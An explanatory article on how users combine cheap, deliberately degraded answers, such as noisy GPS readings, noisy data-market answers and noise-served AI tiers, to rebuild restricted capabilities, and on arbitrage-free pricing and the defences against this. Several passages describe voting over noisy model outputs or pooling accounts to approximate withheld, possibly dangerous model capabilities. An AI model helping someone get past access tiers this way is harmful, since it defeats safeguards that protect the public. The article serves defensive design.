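# Preventing users from rebuilding restricted AI capabilities out of cheap, degraded answers

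## How combining degraded answers can restore the original

Providers of data, measurements and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often offer one product at several levels of quality, called access tiers, each with its own conditions of entry. Users who pay more, or whose identity the provider has checked, get the full version, called the restricted capability. Everyone else gets degraded answers, which the provider deliberately makes worse by adding random error, leaving out detail or using a weaker system. Because degraded answers are usually cheap and plentiful, a user can sometimes collect enough of them and combine them, a process called aggregation, into something close to the answer the provider meant to withhold.

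The Global Positioning System (GPS) had two such tiers in the 1990s. From March 1990 the US Department of Defense varied the clocks on its satellites to add errors to the public signal, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Receivers with the right encryption keys could remove the errors. An error table from the National Academies lists horizontal accuracy as 16.4 metres for authorised users and 101.2 metres for the public. Civilians could get a more accurate position by standing still and averaging many readings. In an example from UNAVCO's classroom tutorial *Selective Availability and the GPS Receiver*, averaging one reading a minute for fifteen minutes improves accuracy from 100 metres to 30.

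### The averaging law

Suppose each noisy answer equals the truth plus a random error. The errors average out to zero over many draws, and they are independent, so that one error gives no hint of the next. Their variance, which measures how widely they scatter, is s. When independent errors add up, their variances add up too, so the sum of n errors has variance ns. The mean is that sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The mean of n answers therefore has variance

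ns / n² = s / n.

Precision (one divided by variance) rises from 1/s to n/s, so each extra answer adds 1/s. The typical error falls more slowly, with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. By this law, averaging fifteen GPS readings should reduce the error from 100 metres to about 26, close to the tutorial's round figure. Real errors that drift slowly from minute to minute would average out less well.

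*A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2013) applies the same arithmetic to prices. In its example, a seller offers an answer with variance 10 for $5 and the same answer with variance 1 for $200. Nobody should pay the $200, because a buyer can purchase the $5 answer ten times and average the results, which gives variance 1 for $50. Economists call this arbitrage. It works because the seller in the model keeps no record of past buyers or answers and so draws fresh noise for every query.

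### When the errors resemble each other

Independence is a strong assumption. Two answers from related sources tend to err in the same direction, and the correlation r measures how strongly: 0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones. The variance of a sum then includes a term for every pair of errors. There are n variances of size s and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs, and dividing the total by n² gives

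s(r + (1 − r) / n).

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) contains a short proof, and *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds that r can stand for the average correlation when the pairs differ. Only the second part of the expression shrinks as answers accumulate. The first part, rs, stays. For s = 10 the difference looks like this:

| Answers averaged | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.3 |
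|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.007 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the buyer who wanted a variance of 1 never gets it, however much he spends. When answers have correlation r, n of them are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. A hundred answers at r = 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent ones.

Language models show correlations of this size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other and compared their verdicts with those of a hundred human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above roughly 2.6.

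### Bias never averages out

An error that every answer shares in full is a bias. If each answer equals the truth plus a constant b plus independent noise, the average settles on the truth plus b. Its mean squared error is

b² + s / n.

With a bias of b = 2 and a variance of s = 10, one answer has an expected squared error of 14. Averaging a hundred answers reduces it to 4.1, but averaging more can't reduce it below 4. The user can't detect this remaining error from the spread of the answers, which depends only on s, so a hundred answers that agree closely may all be wrong by about the same amount.

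Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of real models' error is of this kind. They put Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly, to 15 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The main set had 529 questions, and each model answered each question about 350 times. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around their own mean, as the averaging law requires, but that mean was usually wrong. Averaging thirty answers reduced a model's error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

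The error that all of a model's answers share is a bias on any single question, and it appears as a correlation across a set of questions because two answers from the model miss the same questions in the same direction. In the same experiment, the median correlation was 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

A user with outside information can sometimes reduce error below the floor that bias sets. The National Research Council report describes how civilian GPS users did this with ground reference stations, which broadcast corrections that removed the deliberate error. This worked because one correction served every receiver in the area. A language model's errors are harder to correct this way. When Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated their models on questions with known answers, they removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low,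 but the errors specific to each question remained.

### What recovery requires

The formulas imply several conditions, and the first is that the user needs a way to combine the answers. The user can average numbers or take a majority vote on multiple-choice answers, but can't average two essays. Even a vote may discard much of the information in the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

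The errors must also differ from one query to the next, and the answers must centre on the correct one. Repetition adds nothing if the error is the same each time, and it gives a wrong result if the answers centre on something else.

Finally, queries must be cheap enough to repeat. Reducing the variance from s to t takes s/t independent answers, so reducing it from 10 to 0.01 takes 1,000 answers, which cost $5,000 at the seller's price of $5 each. If the errors have correlation r, the number of answers needed is s(1 − r) / (t − rs), which grows without limit as t approaches rs. With s = 10 and r = 0.3, reaching a variance of 4 takes 7 answers, and reaching 3.1 takes 70.

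One way a user can combine degraded answers is to repeat a question and average the results. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who charges $500 for a sales forecast with noise of variance 1 and $200 for one with variance 2. A buyer can get variance 1 for $400 by averaging two of the cheaper forecasts.

A user may also combine different sources, such as GPS readings with a ground station's corrections, or answers from several companies' models. This helps to the extent that the sources make different errors. In the Fermi experiment, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them would be worth about 1.65 independent answers, which is more than the earlier 1.1 but still very few. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and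 between more accurate models.

The averaging law does not apply to splitting one question into several, because the answers can be exact. Wu and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who wants a table of target customers. The seller charges $3,000 for the whole table but $1,000 each for the male and female halves, so the advertiser buys both exact halves and saves $1,000.

### Ways of degrading an answer

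How well these methods work depends on what the provider did to the answer.

Adding noise to the answer is the form of degradation most exposed to this attack. *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for serving free and premium users from a single model. A model scores every candidate output before picking one, and the method adds random noise to each score. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, moderate noise lowered the accuracy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B from 80.74% to 59.36%. The noise centres on zero and is independent for each score. If two candidates' scores differ by Δ, noise of standard deviation σ preserves their order with probability Φ(Δ / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. This probability is always above one half. If the provider draws new noise for every query,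 the candidate that the full model prefers therefore wins more often than it loses, and a majority vote over enough queries reveals it. *A Slice or the Whole Pie?* (Tao, 2025), a student report on a closely related method, lists among its limitations that users might aggregate the outputs of lower tiers to approximate the full model. However, the voting argument covers only a single choice. A long text consists of many choices, each of which affects the next, and two noisy texts seldom line up well enough for a vote.

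A provider can instead add noise once to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then release or serve the distorted copy. The same distortion affects every answer from that copy, so combining many of its answers still leaves a bias. To reduce that bias, the user would need to combine answers from several copies with independent distortions.

A provider can withhold detail without adding randomness, for example by giving the model's final answer but not its confidence in it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access for outside evaluators in a similar way, from outputs alone, to partial information such as word probabilities, to full access to the model's internals. If the output is always the same, repeating a question reveals nothing new, so the user has to ask different questions that each disclose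 a little. When a language model picks its replies at random, the user can estimate the hidden probability of each reply from how often it appears, more accurately with more tries.

Developers commonly restrict access to dangerous knowledge by substituting a weaker model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes how they give the public a "safe" model without sensitive capabilities, such as advanced virology, and keep the full model behind controlled access. Averaging the weaker model's replies converges on its own typical answer rather than the stronger model's, and the Fermi results suggest that this can be far from the truth. Substitution therefore resists averaging better than added noise does, although a user may still split a task or pick out a good reply from many.

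### Protecting revenue and protecting the public

A provider that degrades answers to protect its revenue can tolerate reconstruction as long as it costs at least the listed price of the accurate answer. The seller with the $5 and $200 answers could lower the expensive one to $50 or raise the cheap one to $20. Either change means the buyer no longer saves money by combining cheap answers, though he can still reach variance 1 that way. Li and colleagues explicitly accept this. Their scheme allows even full disclosure to a buyer who pays enough, and its pricing rule is meant to ensure that the people behind the data are fairly compensated.

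Making reconstruction expensive is not enough when the aim is to protect the public. The United States degraded GPS for national security reasons until May 2000, according to the government's page *Selective Availability*. Charging a high price for accurate positions would have done little to stop a hostile military. *No More, No Less* (2026) sets a similar standard for language models: a request may be useful to one class of users, while the behaviour it asks for must be unattainable for another. Reconstruction has to fail even for a user who can pay. It may also have to stop well short of the original if a partly restored answer is enough to do harm.

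The averaging law leaves such a provider with a few options. It can limit the number of queries. It can add more noise to each answer the more queries it allows, as *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) recommends for statistical databases, but this makes the answers less accurate for honest users. To keep the variance at 10 after someone averages a hundred answers, each answer needs a variance of 1,000, even for a user who asks only once. Or it can use fixed noise, which is the same every time a question is repeated, so averaging doesn't remove it, as in the system *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes.

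Separate accounts matter for both aims. If a seller tries to protect revenue by raising the price after a customer's first few purchases, the customer can open new accounts and pay the starting price each time. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated purchases and purchases under several identities as equivalent. A price list that withstands repeated purchases also withstands multiple identities, so the seller does not need to know who is buying.

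A limit on queries per account is weak if one person can open several accounts. Averaging ten answers whose independent errors have variance 10 reduces the variance to 1, but someone with ten accounts can average a hundred answers and reduce it to 0.1. The provider can prevent this only if it can tell which accounts belong to the same person, and even a reliable identity check does not stop different people from pooling their answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes vetting and full logging for the most capable systems, identified users in the middle tier, and anonymous access to deliberately limited systems at the bottom. The provider would know least about the users of the bottom tier, so that tier is safe only if its answers stay limited when someone combines many of them.

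## Noisy answers and noisy models priced by accuracy

If a seller charges $5 for an answer with variance 10 and $200 for one with variance 1, a buyer can average ten independent $5 answers and get variance 1 for $50. Li and colleagues ask which price lists leave buyers nothing to gain from combining purchases. Their results cover numerical answers from a database, and later researchers applied the same reasoning to machine learning models and to database queries of every kind.

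### A market for noisy answers

In the market that Li and colleagues describe, many people each contribute a record about themselves. A trusted market maker holds the records, sells answers about them, and passes money on to the contributors. The buyer submits a question and v, the largest variance he will accept. The market maker computes the exact answer, adds random noise with mean zero and variance at most v, and charges a price that depends only on the question and v. The questions are linear, meaning that every answer is a weighted sum of counts, such as the number of women over 40 who gave a candidate the top rating.

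In one example, a thousand voters have rated a candidate from 0 to 5, and a buyer wants the total. Each voter asks $10 for an exact rating, so the exact total costs $10,000. A noisy total with variance 5,000 lies within 300 of the truth about 94% of the time. It reveals so little about any one voter that each accepts a tenth of a cent for it, so the buyer pays $1. The market maker must also price totals with variances in between. A total with variance 50 can cost at most $100, because the buyer could otherwise buy the $1 answer a hundred times and average the results.

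Li and colleagues call a price list arbitrage-free if no answer costs more than a set of other answers from which the buyer could derive it. Suppose he buys answers to questions q₁, …, qₖ with variances v₁, …, vₖ, multiplies each answer by a number cᵢ and adds up the results. This gives him an answer to question q with variance v or better if

c₁q₁ + … + cₖqₖ = q and c₁²v₁ + … + cₖ²vₖ ≤ v.

Averaging n copies of one answer is the special case in which all the questions are the same and every cᵢ is 1/n.

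It follows that a noisier answer can't cost more than a more accurate answer to the same question. The price also can't fall too steeply as the noise increases. Suppose a seller charges $100 for variance 1 and divides that price by the square of the variance, so that variance 10 costs $1. A buyer can then average ten of those answers to get variance 1 for $10 instead of $100. Li and colleagues prove that any price that falls faster than 1/v, where v is the variance, allows this kind of arbitrage.

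A price inversely proportional to v has the form f(q)²/v, where f measures the size of the question q. It is arbitrage-free if and only if f is a semi-norm. A semi-norm behaves like a length, in that doubling every weight in the question doubles f, and f for the sum of two questions never exceeds the sum of their separate values. For example, f can be the largest weight in the question. The seller can turn any arbitrage-free price into another, for instance by taking its square root or capping it at a fixed amount.

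### Adding up precision

The rule becomes simpler when all the purchases answer the same question and the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. Suppose a buyer holds k answers with independent errors of variances v₁, …, vₖ. He can combine them into a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The variance of that average is smallest when each weight is proportional to the answer's precision, xᵢ = 1/vᵢ. With X for the sum of the precisions, the weights are xᵢ/X, and the variance of the average is

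Σ (xᵢ/X)² · (1/xᵢ) = (Σ xᵢ) / X² = 1/X.

The combined answer therefore has precision X, so a bundle is worth the sum of its precisions. The buyer can't get a more precise answer from any other method whose results centre on the truth. Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018) derive this limit in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* from the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how accurate an unbiased estimate can be.

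Let p(x) be the price of an answer with precision x. The price list is arbitrage-free if it meets two conditions:

- p is non-decreasing, so more precision never costs less.
- p is subadditive, so p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y) for any two precisions x and y.

If the first condition fails, the buyer orders a more precise answer than he needs and pays less. If the second fails, he buys x and y separately and combines them. When both hold, no bundle can undercut the list. A bundle that provides precision x must contain precisions x₁, …, xₖ that add up to at least x, and its cost is

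p(x₁) + … + p(xₖ) ≥ p(x₁ + … + xₖ) ≥ p(x).

Applying the second condition repeatedly gives p(nx) ≤ n · p(x), so n times the precision may cost at most n times as much. In the opening example, a variance of 10 is a precision of 0.1, and a variance of 1 is a precision of 1. A seller who charges $5 for the first may charge from $5 to $50 for the second. To charge $200, he would have to offer forty times the original precision, a variance of 0.25.

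The seller can still set prices in many ways within these limits. Each price list below starts at $5 for variance 10 and is arbitrage-free.

| Variance | Price proportional to precision | Price proportional to its square root | Proportional price, capped at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | $50 | $15.81 | $50 |
| 0.1 | $500 | $50 | $200 |
| 0.01 | $5,000 | $158.11 | $200 |
| 0 (exact) | unlimited | unlimited | $200 |

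No arbitrage-free list with the same starting price can charge more at these variances than the proportional list. To sell the exact answer, a seller needs a list that levels off, as the capped one does. For the thousand voters, Li and colleagues propose a smooth curve that charges $1 for variance 5,000, $99.94 for variance 50 and $10,000 for the exact total. The curve charges about $6,400 for variance 0.5, while a buyer would have to spend $10,000 to reach that variance by averaging $1 answers.

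### Noise of other shapes

Li and colleagues guarantee protection only against buyers who combine answers linearly. They acknowledge that nonlinear methods can achieve a smaller variance when the noise isn't Gaussian. Their own market is affected because its formula for paying data owners assumes Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The median of many answers with Laplace noise has about half the variance of their mean. If answers with variance 10 sell for $5 each, a buyer could therefore reach variance 0.01 for about $2,500 instead of $5,000, and the proportional price list would no longer be arbitrage-free.

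They also give an extreme case in which the noise is almost always zero but very rarely astronomically large. The variance is enormous, so the answer sells for very little, yet nearly every buyer receives the exact value. Pricing by variance is therefore sound only if the seller also fixes the shape of the noise distribution.

### Noisy copies of a trained model

Sellers can also add noise to whole models. Wu and colleagues describe releasing noisy models as a natural way to offer several versions of a product that costs almost nothing to copy. Chen and colleagues worked out prices for these noisy models.

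In their market, a seller owns a valuable dataset, and a broker trains the best possible model on it once. The model is a list of parameters, such as the coefficients of a linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs. For each order, the broker adds fresh Gaussian noise to every parameter, with more noise for cheaper copies, and gives the buyer the result. The buyer chooses a point on a curve relating price to expected error, or names the largest error or the highest price he will accept. The broker can fill orders immediately because he doesn't retrain the model.

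Chen and colleagues measure the noise by δ, the expected squared distance between the copy's parameters and the original's. A buyer who averages the parameters of two copies, with noise δ₂ and δ₃, can obtain a copy with noise δ₁, where

1/δ₁ = 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃.

Precisions add here too, with 1/δ as the precision of a copy, so the price is again arbitrage-free if and only if it is non-decreasing and subadditive in 1/δ. A copy with twice the noise must therefore cost at least half as much.

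### Choosing the most profitable list

Many lists satisfy the rule, and the seller wants the one that earns the most. Chen and colleagues assume that the seller knows from market research how many buyers want each level of quality and what they would pay. They prove that even then, finding the best list is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Suppose a seller charges $3 for precision 3 and $5 for precision 5, and wants to charge $7.50 for precision 7. The cheapest way to reach 7 from threes and fives is to buy one of each for $8, so the price holds. A price of $8.50 for precision 8 would fail, because the same pair provides precision 8 for $8. With many levels on offer, the seller has to know whether some combination of smaller levels adds up exactly to a larger one, which is a classic hard problem. For noisy answers, Li and colleagues considered a market maker who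 fixes a few prices and derives all others from the cheapest combination of those. They proved that finding this combination is also computationally hard.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that the price per unit of precision never rise as precision rises, a stricter condition that is easier to check. Any price list that meets it is arbitrage-free, provided the price itself never falls as precision rises. Their algorithm finds the highest-earning list of this kind in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of quality levels. They prove that this list earns at least half as much as the best arbitrage-free list.

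The loss can be much smaller than half. One of their examples has four levels, with precision 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one buyer at each level. These buyers would pay up to $100, $150, $280 and $350 respectively. The possible lists compare as follows.

| Price list | Precision 1 | Precision 2 | Precision 3 | Precision 4 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer's full valuation | $100 | $150 | $280 | $350 | $880, if nobody combines |
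| Best arbitrage-free list | $100 | $150 | $250 | $300 | $800 |
| Best list under the stricter condition | $100 | $150 | $225 | $300 | $775 |
| Best single price | $280 | $280 | $280 | $280 | $560 |

The first list fails because the third buyer can combine precision 1 and precision 2 for $250, and the fourth can buy precision 2 twice for $300. Preventing this costs the seller $80, and the stricter condition costs him another $25.

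Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on six datasets with 9 to 90 input variables. At every noise level, they generated 2,000 noisy copies of the trained model and measured their errors on test data. The average error fell steadily as the noise decreased. They then compared their prices with four simpler price lists, under various assumptions about what buyers want and can pay. Their prices brought in up to 81.2 times as much revenue and let up to 121.1 times as many buyers afford a model. Both figures are best cases, and one of the simpler lists charged everyone the most that any buyer would pay, which most buyers would refuse. When the researchers could also compute the true optimum, their algorithm came very close to it and was several orders of magnitude faster. The experiments involved no real customers, so they show how well the algorithm sets prices when demand is known. A real seller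 would have to estimate demand first.

### Pricing by privacy

*Dealer* (2020) argues that the size of the noise does not directly match what a model is worth to its buyer, and proposes a different market. Its broker trains a series of models under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Models with stronger privacy form the lower tiers. The broker sets prices by ε and separately estimates how useful each model will be to buyers. Again, the aim is to stop anyone from assembling a higher-tier model from cheaper lower-tier ones.

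A similar rule should apply here. Li and colleagues note that when a buyer combines several results, the total privacy loss, ε, is at most the sum of the separate losses. A price that is non-decreasing and subadditive in ε therefore prevents arbitrage, as long as the model sold at the combined ε is at least as good as anything the buyer could build from the separate results.

*Dealer* also lets data owners set a hard limit on privacy loss, beyond which the broker may not train on their data at any price. This limit applies only to training, so a limit on how many models one buyer may collect would be a separate measure.

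### Questions of every kind

Sellers of data also offer exact tables, random samples and yes-or-no answers, for which variance may not be a useful measure. *On Arbitrage-free Pricing for General Data Queries* (Lin and Kifer, 2014) studies prices for arbitrary questions, including those with noisy answers. It gives new conditions that any arbitrage-free price must meet and proves several negative results. Arbitrage is harder to avoid when pricing is more flexible, and trying to avoid it often leads to unreasonable prices.

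Deep and Koutris (2017), in *The Design of Arbitrage-Free Data Pricing Schemes*, show how this happens for exact answers. A buyer starts out knowing only which databases the seller might hold. Each answer rules some of them out, and two answers together rule out every database that either one does. Deep and Koutris prove that an arbitrage-free price must be non-decreasing and subadditive in the set of databases that the answer rules out, which is the same rule as before with this set in place of precision.

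Suppose a table records a 0 or a 1 for each of ten people, so there are 1,024 possible tables. One arbitrage-free price for an answer is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tables it rules out. One person's entry rules out 512 tables and costs 9. The whole table rules out 1,023 and costs just under 10, so a buyer of one entry pays about 90% of the full price for a tenth of the data.

Other formulas can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Each answer to a yes-or-no question rules out every database that would give the other answer, so the two answers together rule out every database. By subadditivity, their prices must then add up to at least the price of the whole dataset, so one of them must cost at least half that price. Deep and Koutris prove a general version of this for every question whose answer the buyer doesn't already know.

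The seller can instead set a price for each question that doesn't depend on the answer. A lucky buyer might then pay a small sum to ask whether a table has any rows, learn that it has none, and so know the entire table. Deep and Koutris show that, for a standard class of database questions, ruling out such luck requires charging as much for every informative question as for the whole dataset. A seller who tolerates it can charge according to how much information the buyer should expect to gain. If all 1,024 possible tables are equally likely, one entry then costs a tenth of the full price. Occasional luck does little harm to revenue, but a provider that withholds dangerous information can't accept it so easily, because one lucky buyer may be enough to cause the harm the provider is trying to prevent.

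### Why a price cannot forbid

The rule also puts a ceiling on the cost of any accuracy. If a seller offers precision x at price p(x) and places no limit on purchases, a buyer can reach any higher precision y for at most

⌈y/x⌉ · p(x),

where ⌈y/x⌉ is y/x rounded up to a whole number. This amount is finite however large y is. The seller of the $5 answers can list variance 0.01 at a million dollars, or refuse to sell it at all, and a buyer can still reach it for $5,000.

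Li and colleagues point out that averaging reduces noise without eliminating it, so a buyer can reach any variance except exactly zero. For many questions this makes little difference. A count, for example, is a whole number, so a buyer can round his average to the nearest one. At variance 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.1, and rounding gives the wrong count only if the error exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations. Gaussian errors are that large less than once in a million times, so in practice $5,000 buys the exact count.

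The seller can make accuracy more expensive only by raising the price of rough answers. For an answer with variance 0.01 to cost a million dollars, each variance-10 answer would have to cost $1,000, because averaging a thousand of them gives the same accuracy. An honest user who wants a single rough answer would then pay two hundred times the original price. A hundred buyers who want the accurate answer could split its cost and pay $10,000 each.

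Li and colleagues regard unlimited purchases as an advantage over a privacy budget, which is a fixed limit on how much an analyst may learn from the data. But with unlimited purchases, the buyer decides how much privacy the people behind the data lose, and those people do not. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Pricing Private Data with Personalized Differential Privacy and Partial Arbitrage Freeness*, object that strict privacy regulations may not allow buyers to purchase any level of privacy loss they like. The objection is stronger when the restricted capability is dangerous, because a price deters people who would gain less from the capability than it costs to reconstruct, but anyone who values it more and has the money will pay.

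### Why the guarantee does not extend to large models

Chen and colleagues assume that training minimises a strictly convex function. Such a function curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, so it can have only one lowest point. Standard forms of linear and logistic regression have training objectives of this shape. Under this assumption, there is a single best set of parameters, and the noisy copies of the model are scattered around it.

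They also need the error that buyers care about to be strictly convex, so that each increase in noise raises the expected error. Gaussian noise is equally likely to push a parameter up or down by a given amount, and with a strictly convex error, the average of the two resulting errors grows with the size of the push. For squared error, the expected extra error is proportional to the variance of the noise. Every noise level then corresponds to exactly one level of expected error, so the broker can convert a price list for precision into one for predictive accuracy without creating arbitrage.

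Unlike a bowl, the training objective of a large neural network has many equally low points. For example, swapping two of the network's internal units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. A buyer could therefore hold a network that works as well as the broker's but has very different parameters, so distance from the broker's parameters no longer measures quality. A point midway between two good networks may also be a bad one. If the error is (w² − 1)², for instance, w = 1 and w = −1 are both perfect, but their average, w = 0, has an error of 1.

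A buyer can still average several noisy copies of the same network, because they all scatter around the same parameters and their precisions add up as before. But the broker loses most of his protection, because Chen and colleagues prove only that there is no cheaper way to get an unbiased estimate of the broker's own parameters. A buyer might instead train a cheap noisy copy further on his own data and reach a different set of parameters that is equally good. The broker also has no proof that more noise always makes a network worse, so he can't be sure how much ability he is selling at each price. Chen and colleagues say their framework applies to any model, which is true of the algebra, but they leave neural networks to future work. Their largest experiment used 90 input variables, while even the smallest language model in the Fermi experiment had 3 billion parameters.

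Selling answers instead of parameters causes further problems. In a linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the parameters. If the noise in the parameters averages zero, so does the noise in the prediction, and averaging the predictions of many noisy copies recovers the original. This fails when the answer depends on the parameters in a more complicated way. Suppose the answer is w² and the full model has w = 3, which gives 9. If the broker adds noise of variance 1 to w, the average answer is 10, and no amount of averaging removes the extra 1. Adding up precisions would then overstate what a bundle is worth. For an essay or a computer program, the seller can't state a variance to put on the price list, and a buyer who collects ten may need only one good one.

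## Prices when buyers care about decisions rather than exact reconstruction

The subadditive price rule for noisy answers and models stops buyers from rebuilding an expensive product out of cheap ones, but many buyers don't need to rebuild it. A shopkeeper who buys a sales forecast to decide how much stock to order may decide nearly as well with a few rough forecasts as with a single accurate one. Wu and colleagues therefore value information by how much it improves the buyer's decision.

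### Information as help with a decision

In the model, the world is in one of several states, such as high or low demand. The buyer doesn't know which, but starts with a prior, a probability for each state. Each product is a signal whose result depends partly on the state and partly on chance. The buyer sees the result, revises those probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The product's value V is the expected payoff with the signal minus the expected payoff without it.

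Buyers with the same payoffs form a type. The seller knows the prior and the types, and designs one product for each type. Any buyer can purchase any finite bundle of products, including several copies of one product with independent errors, through one or more accounts.

A price list is arbitrage-free in this model if, for every type and every bundle B,

V(intended product) − its price ≥ V(B) − the total price of B.

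The condition concerns the buyer's net gain, so a bundle can violate it even if it is less accurate than the intended product.

### Blackwell dominance

Some signals are better than others for every possible buyer. One signal Blackwell-dominates another if a person who holds the first could imitate the second by randomly scrambling its result, without learning anything more about the state. For example, a yes/no signal that is right 90% of the time dominates one that is right 70% of the time, because reversing the better signal's result with probability one quarter makes it right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal dominates another exactly when it is at least as valuable for every prior and every decision.

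Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, call this a demanding condition. For many pairs of signals, it holds in neither direction. For example, an exact report of someone's income helps with some decisions for which an exact report of their age is useless, and vice versa.

Wu and colleagues show that the earlier price rules are special cases of a rule based on dominance. Under this rule, a product must cost at least as much as any product it dominates, and a bundle of two products must cost no more than the two bought separately. For exact database answers, one answer dominates another if anyone who knows the first can work out the second. For copies of a model with Gaussian noise added, the more precise copy dominates because its holder can imitate the other by adding more noise.

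They also prove that two noisy copies are worth exactly as much as one copy with their combined precision, whatever the buyer wants to decide. The buyer can replace the two copies with their precision-weighted average. The difference between the copies is only noise and is independent of that average, so someone who has only the average can generate a random difference and produce a pair statistically identical to the original. The pair is therefore worth no more than the average. Chen and colleagues had established this limit only for unbiased estimates.

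### A better deal without reconstruction

Suppose a buyer earns $100 for guessing correctly whether a statement is true, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A blind guess is worth $50 on average. One signal is right 90% of the time and costs $20, so it raises the expected payoff by $40 and leaves a net gain of $20. Another signal is right 70% of the time and costs $2. If the buyer takes three of these and follows the majority, the chance of being right is

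0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

The table compares larger bundles at two possible prices for the cheap signal.

| Purchase | Chance of being right | Value before payment | Net gain at $2 per cheap signal | Net gain at $2.50 per cheap signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cheap signal | 70.0% | $20.00 | $18.00 | $17.50 |
| 3 cheap signals | 78.4% | $28.40 | $22.40 | $20.90 |
| 5 cheap signals | 83.7% | $33.69 | $23.69 | $21.19 |
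| 7 cheap signals | 87.4% | $37.40 | $23.40 | $19.90 |
| 9 cheap signals | 90.1% | $40.12 | $22.12 | $17.62 |
| 1 expensive signal | 90.0% | $40.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

When cheap signals are $2 each, the buyer's best purchase is five of them. Together they are less accurate than the expensive signal, but the buyer saves $10 and gives up $6.31 in expected payoff. This price list also breaks the dominance rule, because nine cheap signals match the expensive one for $18.

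Pricing the cheap signal at $2.50 satisfies the dominance rule, because the nine cheap signals needed to match the expensive one cost $22.50. But the buyer still does better with five cheap signals, for a net gain of $21.19. To keep this buyer from choosing them over the expensive signal, the seller has to charge at least $2.80 for each cheap signal, while the dominance rule allows any price from about $2.23.

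Wu and colleagues prove the same point with another example, in which a buyer gets everything he needs without buying the rest. The state consists of three independent yes/no facts, X, Y and Z. Scaled to dollars, one buyer would pay up to $25 to learn X and another up to $25 to learn Y. A third earns $100 for guessing both X and Y correctly, so he would pay up to $75 to learn them. The seller offers X for $25, Y for $25 and all three facts for $75. This list satisfies the dominance rule because nobody can reconstruct Z from X and Y. But the third buyer doesn't need Z, so he buys X and Y separately for $50. If he paid $75 for all three facts instead, the seller would earn $125 in total. The most that any arbitrage-free list can earn is $100.

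These prices come to $25 per bit of information. Wu and colleagues prove that charging in proportion to the information a buyer can expect to gain always satisfies the dominance rule, but these prices fail against a buyer who needs only some of that information.

The two approaches differ more on exact answers. Averaging never removes all the noise, so no number of noisy answers dominates an exact one, and the dominance rule alone would let a seller charge any amount for an exact answer. But if a buyer can round his averaged count to the nearest whole number and be wrong less than once in a million times, he would gain less than a hundredth of a cent from the exact answer, even with $100 at stake.

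The dominance rule is sufficient for buyers who gain nothing until a product reaches a fixed standard. Wu and colleagues give the example of a lender whose screening rule needs both the income and the debts of every applicant, so an incomplete bundle is worthless to it. A provider who withholds a capability for safety reasons can't assume that every user is like this.

Collecting many answers can also change which product is better. Mu and colleagues compare a yes/no signal with one that returns a number between 0 and 1. With an even prior, a single yes/no signal leads to a correct guess 56.5% of the time, and a single numerical signal 56.25%. Neither signal dominates the other, but a large enough collection of numerical signals dominates an equally large collection of yes/no signals. A seller who ranks access tiers by the quality of one answer would rank these two in the wrong order for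 a buyer who collects many.

### Endless bundles to check

In the example, two cheap signals are worth no more than one, because if they disagree, the buyer has to guess as if they had neither. Adding a third raises the combined value by $8.40. A seller who checked only pairs of products, as the subadditive rule allows, would miss this increase.

A larger majority is always more reliable. Going from 2r + 1 signals to 2r + 3 changes the verdict in only two cases. The correct side may have been one vote short and then gained two, or one vote ahead and then lost two. If each signal is right with probability p, the net improvement is

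C(2r + 1, r) × (p(1 − p))^(r + 1) × (2p − 1),

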